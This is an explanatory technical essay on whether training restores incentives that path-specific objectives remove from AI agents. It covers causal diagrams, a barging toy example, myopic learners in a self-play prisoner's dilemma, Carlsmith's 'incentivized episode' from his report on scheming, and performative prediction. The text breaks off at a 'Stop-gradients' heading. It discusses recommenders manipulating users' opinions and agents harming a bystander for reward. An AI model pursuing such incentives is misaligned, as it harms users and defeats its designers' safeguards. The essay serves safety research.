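# Whether training brings back incentives that path-specific objectives remove

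## What a path-specific objective removes

A path-specific objective scores an artificial agent without counting some of the effects of its actions. The designers choose a part of the world that the agent should not use as a tool, such as the tastes of a news recommender's users, and compute the score as if the agent's actions had no effect on that part. The agent may still change people's tastes, but doing so does not improve its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for situations where it is hard to write down a good reward for the chosen part of the world, and where an agent that deliberately tried to influence that part could easily do harm.

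Recommenders show why designers might want this. A system that earns a point per click can raise its score by learning what its users like or by making them more predictable, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

However, an objective produces an agent only through training, which runs over many episodes, often in an environment that retains the effects of earlier ones. Whether training can restore an incentive that the objective removed is a separate question, and answering it first requires some technical background.

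### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs without loops in which each arrow stands for a direct causal effect. A decision node represents the agent's choice. Utility nodes represent quantities the agent cares about, and its goal is to maximize their expected sum. All other nodes are chance nodes. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can observe before it chooses.

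*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the program can observe only the step count from a fitness tracker. So the diagram has arrows from activity to step count, from step count to the recommendation, and from both activity and the recommendation to fitness.

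The graph records only which things affect which. To calculate anything, we also need the functions that determine each node's value from the nodes that point to it, and probabilities for any remaining randomness. A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions, and it is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

An older measure of which variables an optimal agent would use to increase its utility, the value of control, counts any variable the agent would gain from setting at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that this includes too much. A chess program, for example, would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but it may have no way to bring that about. The paper instead looks for variables that the agent can influence and through which that influence affects its utility.

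Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the resulting notion an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. Take a variable *X* and some alternative decision *d*. Let *U*(*X_d*) stand for the utility that would result if *X* took the value it would have had under *d*, while everything else responded to the decision the agent really made. The agent has a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

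E[*U*(*X_d*)] ≠ E[*U*].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive version in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through *X* and another that acts through every other route. There is a control incentive on *X* if the setting of the first copy affects the agent's utility.

The graph alone is often enough to rule out an incentive. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to a utility node through *X*. If there is no such path, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive. A path shows only that some choice would produce it, and the system at hand may have different functions and probabilities. The test is therefore much better at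 ruling incentives out than at establishing them, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

In the recommender's diagram, arrows run from the posts shown to the user's later opinions, from those opinions to clicks, and directly from posts to clicks. The later opinions lie on a path from decision to utility, so they admit a control incentive. For instance, if emotional users click more predictably, a recommender can gain clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The opinions the user held at the start admit no such incentive, since no post can change them.

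The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy pushes a variable in the same direction, there is no control incentive on that variable if the push contributes nothing to utility.

*MONA* (2025) proposes training agents to optimise one step at a time, relying on an overseer's approval for foresight. It uses the path test to show that such an agent has a control incentive only on the state and rewards of the current step. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward over the whole sequence of steps, so it also has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

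### Delicate state and stability

To discourage a recommender from manipulating opinions by punishing manipulation in its reward, somebody would have to specify which opinions users ought to end up with. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state "delicate" when it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily turn out badly).

In their account, a delicate state can be subtle for several reasons. Its possible values may have no defensible ranking, as with political views, or they may have one that nobody trusts the designers to describe. The reward may be clear but unenforceable because the delicate state is the machinery that computes it, and an agent that has altered the machinery may no longer face the penalty. The law may forbid the reward, as it might when the delicate state is the market price of an asset. Designers may also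 want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law as it stands and ignores the political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not remove the incentive to control that state. For example, a reward that counts clicks has no term for opinions, but opinions affect clicks, so there is still a path from posts through opinions to reward.

Removing the control incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at the state is unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, in computer security, a program that makes its user type "delete" and the name of a project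 before erasing it protects well against accidents but gives no protection against an intruder.

They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people already think for themselves while being influenced from many directions. This hypothesis is debatable. A single example of ordinary behaviour that does damage is enough to refute stability, but it is hard to see what would prove it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) treats robustness to unintended influence as an open question for all of the method's applications, from user preferences to self-fulfilling predictions.

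### The objective and Proposition 1

A path-specific objective is based on the path-specific effect, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Both ordinary and path-specific causal effects compare a candidate action, *a*, with a default action, *ā*. To compute an ordinary effect, one puts *a* into the model and lets its consequences spread along every arrow. For a path-specific effect, one first selects the arrows along which they may spread, and every other arrow carries the value that would have occurred under *ā*.

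Farquhar and colleagues apply this to a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose next state depends only on the present state and action. They split the state into a delicate part, *Z*, and a robust part, *S*, which covers what the agent may freely work on. From the current step onwards they then delete the arrows that run from actions to the next value of *Z* and the arrows that run from *S* to the next value of *Z*. The arrows out of *Z* stay in place. The score for an action becomes

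*U*(*π*, *a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

that is, the return when the agent takes *a* now and follows the policy *π* afterwards, with the delicate state set throughout to the value it would have had under the default action. This substitute is the baseline value, and a route from action to reward through the delicate state is now a cut path.

Proposition 1 of their paper establishes two things about this score. First, the edited graph contains no directed path from the action to *Z*, so by the path test it admits no control incentive on *Z*. Second, the path-specific objective equals the expression above up to a constant, the expected utility of the default action, which does not affect which action is best. A policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is therefore also optimal for the ordinary return in the edited one, so the edited graph shows its incentives.

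The proposition covers only optimal policies in that edited graph, not how a learning algorithm arrives at a policy or what a suboptimal policy will do. Editing the graph also doesn't change the world, where actions affect *Z* as before. Farquhar and colleagues note that an optimal policy may still affect the delicate state systematically, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In effect, the agent chooses while, in Carey's phrase, "imagining that it cannot influence" the variable.

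Path-specific objectives differ from impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving some variable away from a baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues observe in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that a recommender under such a penalty has an incentive to keep its users from developing new interests, because new interests count as impact. Under a path-specific objective, the recommender has no incentive to preserve or change users' preferences. The drawback, they also note, is that it has no incentive to break up an echo chamber either.

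The score can also be hard to compute. When effects extend beyond one step, no experiment can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because the action changes the robust state, which then affects reward both along paths that the score keeps and along paths that it drops. In a simulator, designers can supply the missing assumptions and compute the counterfactual directly, but elsewhere they have to approximate it. Applications so far have therefore been small. For example, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) used path-specific objectives against deception in two simple games.

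### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. A person is standing on the short path. Taking that path does nothing while the person is there, but gives a reward of 10 and ends the run if the way is clear. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which gives a reward of 0 and clears the short path. The delicate state is whether the person is on the path or in the river.

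An agent that maximises ordinary return barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. If the score instead holds the person's position fixed at "path", barging no longer helps, because in the calculation the person is still there at the next step and the short path still yields nothing. The long path yields 1, so the optimal agent takes it and forgoes the cold ice cream.

Suppose instead that the person has fallen into the river for some other reason. The person's position when the agent chooses is now "river", so the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it. The agent therefore still responds to the delicate state, but it has no reason to make that state take a particular value.

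To see this at work, the authors also gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. Now and then it barges by accident, finds the person in the river, and then deliberately takes the short path. They evaluated each agent on a corrected return as well, in which barging costs 11, so that barging followed by the short path comes to −1:

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Path-specific score | Return with the barging penalty |
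|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then short path | 10 | n.a. | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, occasional random actions | adapts to the person's position | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The low ordinary return in the second row is intended, since by assumption the reward leaves out something the designers care about. In a world this small, the designers could have added the missing penalty to the reward, and the standard agent would have behaved as they wanted. The method is for cases where nobody knows what the penalty, here −11, should be.

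### Choosing the baseline value

The example used the simplest baseline value, a fixed state. The score holds the delicate state at a recorded value, such as its value at the start or when the agent chooses. This takes designers little work and suits a state that would hardly change anyway. *Agent Incentives* takes this approach in its proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate, frozen model of the user's preferences. The paper warns that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the influence of earlier posts.

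Farquhar and colleagues regard a policy baseline as the most principled choice. The designers name a default policy that they trust, simulate how the delicate state would have developed under it, and insert the result. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. If they lack one but know roughly how the delicate state changes on its own, they can use a state baseline, a rule that forecasts the state's next value from its current value without reference to any policy. Such a rule would suit preferences that slowly strengthen with age.

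Whichever baseline value the designers choose, it must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or it will restore the path they removed. If they take the value from what actually happens under the agent's own policy, the score becomes the ordinary return again, and the control incentive comes back. The usual proofs that learning converges also require that the choice of baseline not depend on the current policy. These conditions don't guarantee that a baseline value will remain suitable over a long series of runs.

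### From an objective to a training process

Everything so far concerns one agent and the best policy for one score. Describing how training searches for that policy requires a few terms.

A run is one stretch of behaviour that the designers treat as a separate episode, such as a single trip to the ice cream or one user's visit to a news site. Persistent shared state is anything that one run can change and that carries over to a later run. A simulator that resets completely after each run has none, while a recommender whose readers come back the next day has a good deal. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour.

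Policy gradients are a common way to improve a policy from experience. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. After the agent has acted, the algorithm shifts the parameters so that actions with good scores become more probable and actions with bad scores less so. In the classic version, REINFORCE, the shift is proportional to

*G* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*),

where *G* is the return that the algorithm credits to the action and the gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count in *G*. At zero, only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is called myopic. The number that a training step really uses is the training score, which may or may not match the objective as the designers wrote it.

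The inner loop is this step-by-step learning of a single learner. An outer loop is any process that compares or adjusts whole learners by their results. In population-based training, for example, many learners train side by side. After a set number of inner steps, called the interval, the outer loop ranks the learners, overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Because the copies include the parameters, the outer loop selects directly among learned behaviours as well as among ways of learning.

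Krueger and colleagues also distinguish an incentive that is present from one that is revealed. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed only if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a classifier would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but the incentive stays hidden as long as training never uses those answers. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

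In a two-run version of the ice cream example, the agent accidentally barges the person into the river during the first run, and nobody pulls them out. The second run begins with the person in the river, so the fixed-state baseline value is "river" and the short path scores 10. The second run scores higher because of the barging, even though no score credited it. Proposition 1 covers each of these decisions separately. This leaves open what happens to the incentive when a later run takes place in a world that earlier runs have changed, and training then acts on the later run's score.

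## The argument from a cut path to a safe trained policy

Proposition 1 is about optimal policies, but Farquhar and colleagues infer from it that an agent trained with the path-specific objective has no control incentive on the delicate state. The objective alone determines which policies are optimal, but the policy that training produces also depends on the data, on the number the algorithm computes from the data, and on anything else that determines which learners survive.

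Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The objective has no path from action to reward through the delicate state. This fails if the designers draw the causal graph wrongly. They might hold fixed the opinions that a survey measures, for example, while the posts also change opinions that the survey never asks about. If those opinions affect clicks, part of the path survives.
2. The training score equals that objective. The objective concerns the clicks that would have occurred if opinions had not responded to the posts, whereas a log records the clicks that did occur. If the algorithm simply counts logged clicks, it is maximising the ordinary return under another name.
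3. The baseline value does not depend on the agent, in this run or in any earlier one. Farquhar and colleagues require that it not depend on the action under evaluation or on the current policy, but their general formulas for all three baselines start from the delicate state as it stands when the agent chooses. If earlier runs produced that state, their influence raises or lowers later scores.
4. Every process that selects among learners uses that score. A company might train several recommenders on the path-specific score and then keep the one that drew the most real clicks. The comparison would favour recommenders that had made their users easier to please, even if no gradient step had done so.
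5. The learned policy pursues only what the score rewards. If this fails, training may work exactly as intended and still produce a policy that tries to change opinions, because some other goal happened to earn equally good scores.

Together, these imply that the trained policy does not use the delicate state as a means to anything else. The policy is safe only if the delicate state is also stable.

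The premises are sufficient for the conclusion, but not all of them are necessary. If one fails, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed, but the influence does not necessarily return. In the two-run ice cream example, the baseline value depends on the earlier run, so the second run scores 10 instead of 1. That higher score favours barging only if some training step credits it to the barging. An algorithm that credits each run's score to that run's own actions would reinforce taking the short path when the way is clear, which is harmless in itself.

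"What the agent is trained to do" can therefore mean four things, and all four may differ for one recommender. Suppose the designers' written objective is the clicks users would make if their opinions had stayed as they were in January. Nobody can observe those hypothetical clicks, so the training score comes from a click-prediction model that the designers refit every month on current users. Each quarter the company keeps whichever version of the recommender has retained the most subscribers, so training as a whole selects for subscriptions as well as predicted clicks. The resulting policy may pursue something else, such as promoting posts that start long arguments, because those posts also got clicks in the training data.

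The problem begins in February, when the refitted click model starts to reflect the recommender's effects on its users in January. Someone who checked only the written objective would not find it.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

To describe where an incentive drops out between the objective and the policy, Krueger and colleagues add a third pair of terms, pursued and eschewed, to the two introduced earlier:

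| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Would the behaviour improve performance? | present | absent |
| Would this learner, with enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour at a rate above chance? | revealed | hidden |
| Does the learner actually behave this way? | pursued | eschewed |

Their example is a recommender that designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. If some types of user are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away, because its accuracy could rise. An algorithm that ignores how its recommendations change the audience may hide that incentive, and an outer loop that compares whole recommenders by their results may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, because learning which posts drive people away might be too hard, or changing individual users' interests might improve accuracy more.

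This makes a good result hard to interpret. If a trained recommender leaves its audience alone, the incentive may be absent or hidden, but the network may also have been too small, the training too short, or the outcome due to luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built extremely simple test environments, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive that training revealed to it.

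A bad result is ambiguous too, because the behaviour can occur as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues define "pursued" only by what the learner does, so the term would cover a recommender that changes its users' tastes by accident. To show that an incentive is responsible, an experimenter has to compare the learner with an otherwise identical one that lacks the incentive.

A path-specific objective is meant to remove the incentive, whereas making a learner myopic, so that it counts only immediate rewards, merely hides it. A myopic score leaves out the future much as a path-specific score leaves out the delicate state, but what one myopic score leaves out can still appear in a later one. Suppose that Monday's posts make users angry, and that angry users click more on Tuesday. The myopic score for Monday's posts omits Tuesday's clicks, but the score for Tuesday's posts includes them in full,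 so the benefit of the anger is still in the data used for training. That benefit stays out of the policy only as long as nothing in the training procedure connects it to Monday's posts. A different algorithm, or an outer loop that ranks recommenders by their clicks on Tuesday, might well make that connection.

With a path-specific objective and a baseline value from outside the process, the designers compute Tuesday's score from the opinions and moods users would have had anyway. Monday's anger then adds nothing to the score on either day. No algorithm that works only from these scores can find a benefit in making users angry, however far ahead it plans.

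This advantage depends on the baseline. If the designers record users' moods again every morning, the baseline for Tuesday is an angry user. Monday's posts still cannot affect Monday's score through mood, but they can affect Tuesday's. The incentive is therefore present again over the two days together, and the objective only hides it, much as myopia does. Similarly, in the ice cream example, two runs without barging score 1 + 1 = 2, whereas barging in the first run lets the agent score 10 in the second run alone.

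Krueger and colleagues observe that practitioners often hide incentives rather than remove them, for example by training offline. Practitioners who didn't realise their algorithm was hiding an incentive would have no particular reason to check whether a small change to the algorithm had revealed it.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

The Monday and Tuesday example assumes that training treats each day separately. Calling a day an episode does not make training treat it as one. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode" in *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), part of a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training to gain power later.

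An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot, at the end of which designers give a reward. The runs in the examples above are intuitive episodes. Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for not optimising, so training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything later. If training lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update can respond to events after training has finished.

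The concept describes the pressure training applies, not the goals the model ends up with. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might still learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time.

Carlsmith suggests that designers often choose intuitive episodes that look like a natural limit to the pressure from training. For example, the environment may reset at the end, or actions in one episode may have no obvious way of affecting the next. To show that the intuitive episode can differ from the incentivized one, he describes an agent that chooses each day between a reward of 1 for itself and a reward of 10 for the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode, but if training pushes the agent to give up its 1, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. In games like this, simple policy-gradient learners keep the 1, while the Q-learning algorithm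 sometimes learns to give it up even when it is set to ignore later rewards.

Language models are a less artificial case. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Carlsmith understands the transformer, the standard architecture for these models, training also encourages the model to use its computation at one token in ways that help it predict later tokens. If so, a designer who called each prediction an episode would be wrong to conclude that training never pressures the model to look further ahead.

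Outer loops can also extend the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, after which the designers keep whichever agent does best in the final game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to improve its play in the last one, this selection would favour doing so. He adds that such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Looser selection, such as researchers trying out algorithms and keeping those that work best, seems to him weak enough to ignore when estimating the probability of scheming. That may not be true for a recommender, because a company that repeatedly keeps the version with the most real clicks is selecting on the quantity that the path-specific objective was meant to replace.

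Carlsmith warns against equating the incentivized episode with the intuitive episode. His report uses "episode" in the incentivized sense, while most people use it in something closer to the intuitive sense, and he worries that readers will take "inappropriate comfort" because of the mismatch. His summary, *New report* (2023), adds that a surface-level description of a training process does not necessarily reveal how long the incentivized episode is. He recommends examining the process in detail and running experiments.

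### The objection to the incentivized episode

A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. We can know by definition which period's events cause the updates, the commenter says, but not what those updates will make a model care about. Only consequences that come after training has ended definitely exert no pressure. The commenter prefers the term "incentivizing episode", which refers to the cause and leaves the effect open.

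The commenter imagines designers who have superb tools for reading a model's internal workings. The designers give reward only during each episode, for whatever internal patterns indicate that the model cares about what happens after the episode. The whole purpose of this training is to produce longer-term concern. The commenter therefore considers it at least misleading to define "directly pressure" in a way that excludes this case.

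The commenter also distinguishes a strict constraint from pressure. A model will seldom need a goal that extends beyond an episode to perform well within it, but there is still pressure toward such a goal if models that perform well are more likely to have one. On this view, the strength of that correlation matters, regardless of whether the influence is direct.

Carlsmith does not appear to have replied to the objection. The pages that collect his comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, both titled *All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*, contain no answer to it.

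His post does anticipate part of it. He considers a company that wants a model to maximise long-term profit, and so rewards it in the short term for actions that look likely to increase that profit. If the oversight is good enough, the policy with the highest reward may be one that really aims for long-term profit. Carlsmith grants that it is more natural in this case to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still places the goal beyond the episode, because the updates are causally sensitive only to events within the shorter period, and he admits that a precise definition might be tricky. A footnote limits this sensitivity to cases where a consequence occurs and an update then responds to it. A supervisor's forecast of the consequence does not count, even though a perfect forecast could lead to identical updates.

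The post thus conflates two ideas, the period that training pressures a model to care about and the period whose events can affect the updates. The objection refutes any claim that these periods must be the same, and the profit example already shows that they can differ. It does not refute the second, causal idea, because no update in either example responds to something that happens after the episode. The practical difference may also be small, since the commenter allows that Carlsmith might only have to expect such pressure to be rare instead of considering it impossible by definition.

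A similar problem can arise with a cut path. Suppose an editor scores each post before readers see it, and gives higher marks to posts that seem likely to win them over to a political party. The score is final before any opinion changes, so no path runs from the post through readers' opinions to the score. The path test correctly finds no control incentive on those opinions, and all five premises may hold. Training would still favour persuasive posts, with changed opinions as a side effect of earning the editor's marks. The designers would have to rely on stability, which is a poor assumption when persuasive posts score higher.

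The causal idea also has a difficulty that the commenter does not raise. In the daily game, Monday's choice affects Tuesday's reward and therefore Tuesday's update. Taken literally, the causal idea would extend the episode to Tuesday under every algorithm, including those that learn to keep the 1. We need to know whether the extra 10 on Tuesday makes the agent more likely, on balance, to repeat the choice that produced it.

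Carlsmith tentatively argues that policy gradients do not create an incentive to optimise across episodes. Whether Tuesday offers a choice between 10 and 11 points or between 0 and 1, keeping the extra point scores better, and the update never reinforces whatever led to the better of the two situations. But he isn't sure that this explanation is complete. If the strength of an update depends on how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected, an agent that cannot tell which situation it is in might get more than it expected whenever it is in the better one. Policies that tend to get there might then receive extra reinforcement, at least early in training. He says he would want to work through the training process in much more detail before concluding that it contains no such incentive.

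## Which training updates respond to effects on later runs

A game small enough to calculate by hand settles Carlsmith's doubt for the simplest policy gradients. Krueger and colleagues built it to test whether supposedly myopic learners really ignore the future. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own past self. Each run consists of one action, and the next run inherits that action as its starting state, which the agent cannot observe. The reward is

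*R* = [last action was cooperate] − ½ [this action is cooperate] − ½,

where a bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

After a defection, the agent gets −½ for defecting and −1 for cooperating. After a cooperation, it gets ½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Cooperating therefore lowers the current run's reward by ½ and raises the next run's reward by 1. In this game, cooperation stands for the behaviour that designers want to avoid, which is changing a persistent shared state so that a later run scores better. They make the agent myopic, with a discount factor of zero, and hope that it defects.

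### The score-function argument

Let *p* be the probability that the agent cooperates. REINFORCE's update uses the gradient of the log-probability, called the score function. With respect to *p*, it is 1/*p* for cooperating and −1/(1 − *p*) for defecting. We can find the average update by taking the three parts of the reward one at a time.

When the agent acts, the last action is already in the past. Write *s* for the first bracket, which is now a fixed 1 or 0. Its average contribution is

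*s* × [*p* × 1/*p* − (1 − *p*) × 1/(1 − *p*)] = *s* × (1 − 1) = 0.

The score function averages to zero because the two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses. The constant −½ drops out for the same reason. The cost of cooperating applies only when the agent cooperates, so it contributes

−½ × *p* × 1/*p* = −½.

The expected slope is therefore −½, whatever the agent did last time. In the original game, the agent's adjustable number passes through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This changes the size of the steps but not the direction in which *p* moves on average.

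Suppose the agent cooperates 80% of the time and has just done so. The extra point it inherits reinforces cooperation with strength 1.25 80% of the time and defection with strength 5 the other 20%. These effects cancel on average, so the inherited point makes the updates noisier without favoring either action.

An agent that benefits from cooperation in an earlier run may get more reward than it expected, as Carlsmith feared. But the surplus reinforces whichever action the agent takes next, and the rarer action gets a proportionally larger push, so the effects cancel on average. Subtracting an expected reward doesn't change this, as long as the expectation doesn't depend on the action the agent is about to take. The result holds for any value of *p*, so it applies early in training as well as late. It also holds if the agent can observe the state, since its action probabilities add up to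 1 in every state. However, because the effects cancel only on average, a run of luck can still push a learner towards cooperation for a while.

### Credit over several runs

Now hold *p* fixed for a long time. The last action was then cooperate with probability *p*, so the mean reward is

*p* − ½*p* − ½ = ½*p* − ½.

This has a slope of +½. It rises from −½ for an agent that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates.

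Between these two cases lies the total reward over *T* runs, where the agent inherits only the starting state *s* from outside. The first run's bracket is *s*, and the other *T* − 1 brackets each have an average of *p*. The expected total is

*s* + (*T* − 1)*p* − ½*Tp* − ½*T*,

and its slope is (*T* − 1) − ½*T* = ½*T* − 1. The agent pays for cooperating *T* times but collects the benefit only *T* − 1 times, because the last payment arrives after the count has stopped. The slope is −½ for one run, zero for two and +½ for three.

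An algorithm that credits the total reward of three or more runs to the actions in them therefore favours cooperation, even if the designers describe each run as a separate episode. Discounting can have the same effect. If the return for an action includes the next run's reward multiplied by a discount factor *γ*, the slope is *γ* − ½, so the algorithm favours cooperation whenever *γ* is above ½. A programmer could cause this just by forgetting to cut off the return at the end of a run.

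If cooperating lowers the current run's payoff by *c* instead of ½, the one-run slope is −*c* and the long-run slope is 1 − *c*, so the slopes have opposite signs for every *c* between 0 and 1.

### Stored data from changing policies

The cancellation can fail even when each run's reward is credited only to that run's own action. The cancellation requires each action to be a fresh draw from the current policy, so that only the policy links the action to the inherited state. Data from a mixture of policies can violate this condition.

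Suppose a learner stores its past runs and values each action by the average reward that came with it. Half of the data come from a long period in which the agent cooperated 90% of the time, and half from one in which it cooperated 10% of the time. Most of the stored cooperations come from the first period, when the previous action was usually cooperation too. As a result, the agent had inherited a cooperation in 82% of the runs in which it cooperated, but in only 18% of those in which it defected. The average rewards are

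- cooperate: 0.82 − ½ − ½ = −0.18
- defect: 0.18 − ½ = −0.32

Cooperating looks better, even though the agent gets ½ less by cooperating in every run. It looks better whenever the gap between the two percentages is more than 50 points. If the policy had never changed, there would be no gap.

Krueger and colleagues propose this as the reason Q-learning sometimes cooperates with a discount factor of zero. Q-learning estimates a value for each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. Informally, an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating last time too, so its reward is probably higher. They suspect that population-based training exploits both this correlation and the longer time-scale.

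A standard correction for the stored data is to weight each run by the inverse of the probability its action had at the time. Both actions then have an average inherited reward of 0.5, and defecting once again scores higher by 0.5. The correction requires a record of those probabilities, which a company's old logs may not contain.

### A constant baseline value

Suppose now that the designers treat the last action as the delicate state and put a constant baseline value *b* in its place. The training score becomes

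*b* − ½ [this action is cooperate] − ½.

The one-run slope is still −½. The long-run mean is now *b* − ½*p* − ½, so its slope is −½ as well:

| What the update credits | Slope with the inherited state | Slope with a constant baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| One run | −½ | −½ |
| The total of *T* runs | ½*T* − 1 | −½*T* |
| The long-run mean | +½ | −½ |

With the stored data, defecting now scores exactly ½ higher than cooperating, however strongly the actions correlate with the states. A one-run learner that scores the inherited state therefore fails to detect an incentive to cooperate that still exists, whereas using a constant baseline value instead removes the incentive.

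These results depend on *b* being the same in every run. If the designers record the last action before each run and use it as the baseline value, *b* is the first bracket again, and all the original slopes return. If *b* instead rises by *w* for each unit increase in the agent's long-run cooperation, the long-run slope is *w* − ½. A positive *w* below ½ therefore weakens the pressure to defect, and a *w* above ½ reverses it.

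### Performatively stable and optimal models

Research on performative prediction studies the same split for predictive models. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

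They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters *θ*, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of the model's error. Their decoupled performative risk is the average loss of one model on data that another model has shaped:

DPR(*θ*, *θ*′) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*′)], with the data *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. In symbols, *θ*′ = *θ* minimises DPR(*θ*, *θ*′) with the first argument held fixed. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises DPR(*θ*, *θ*), the loss of each model on the data that it produces itself. Only the second definition takes into account how the data would change if the model changed.

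The prisoner's dilemma fits this scheme, with rewards in place of losses. If a policy that cooperates with probability *p*′ produced the current state, and a policy that cooperates with probability *p* now acts, the expected reward is *p*′ − ½*p* − ½. For any fixed *p*′, the best choice is *p* = 0, so always defecting is the only stable policy. If the two probabilities must be equal, the best choice is *p* = 1, so always cooperating is optimal. The slope is −½ in *p* and +1 in *p*′, so the total slope is +½ when the two change together. *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the gradient of the risk in the same way, into a part for the model and a part for the data, and retraining follows only the part for the model.

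Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that both the stable and the optimal solutions can involve influence. A feature *X*, equal to +1 or −1, indicates which way the coin leans. The chance of heads is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, and the model predicts ½ + *θX*, so the model's parameter *θ* adds to the lean with strength *ε*. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

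With *μ* = *ε* = 0.2 and *X* = +1, the chance of heads would be 70% if the prediction had no effect. The stable model predicts 75%, and the true chance is then 75%. The optimal model predicts about 83%, and the true chance is then about 77%. This exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate but the coin more predictable, and the expected loss falls from 0.1875 to about 0.1833.

The stable model only reports the true probability, so its influence on the coin is a side effect. The optimal model exaggerates that probability, trading some accuracy for a coin that is easier to predict. A designer who measured only how far the coin's probability had moved could easily confuse the two, because the side effect moves it 5 percentage points and the exaggeration adds less than 2.

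Retraining on the newest data converges to the stable model here. Starting from *θ* = 0, it gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges if the loss is smooth (its slope changes at a rate of at most *β*) and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least *γ* everywhere), and *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* bounds how strongly the data respond to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) restates this condition.

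Retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Each retrained model then predicts the previous outcome, which causes the opposite outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that, for a strongly convex loss that doesn't react too sharply to the data, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to *ε*. Under these conditions, if a system can barely influence its users, ignoring that influence and exploiting it lead to similar models. The bound doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because its reward is linear, and there the stable and optimal solutions are as far apart as they can be.

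### Stop-gradients

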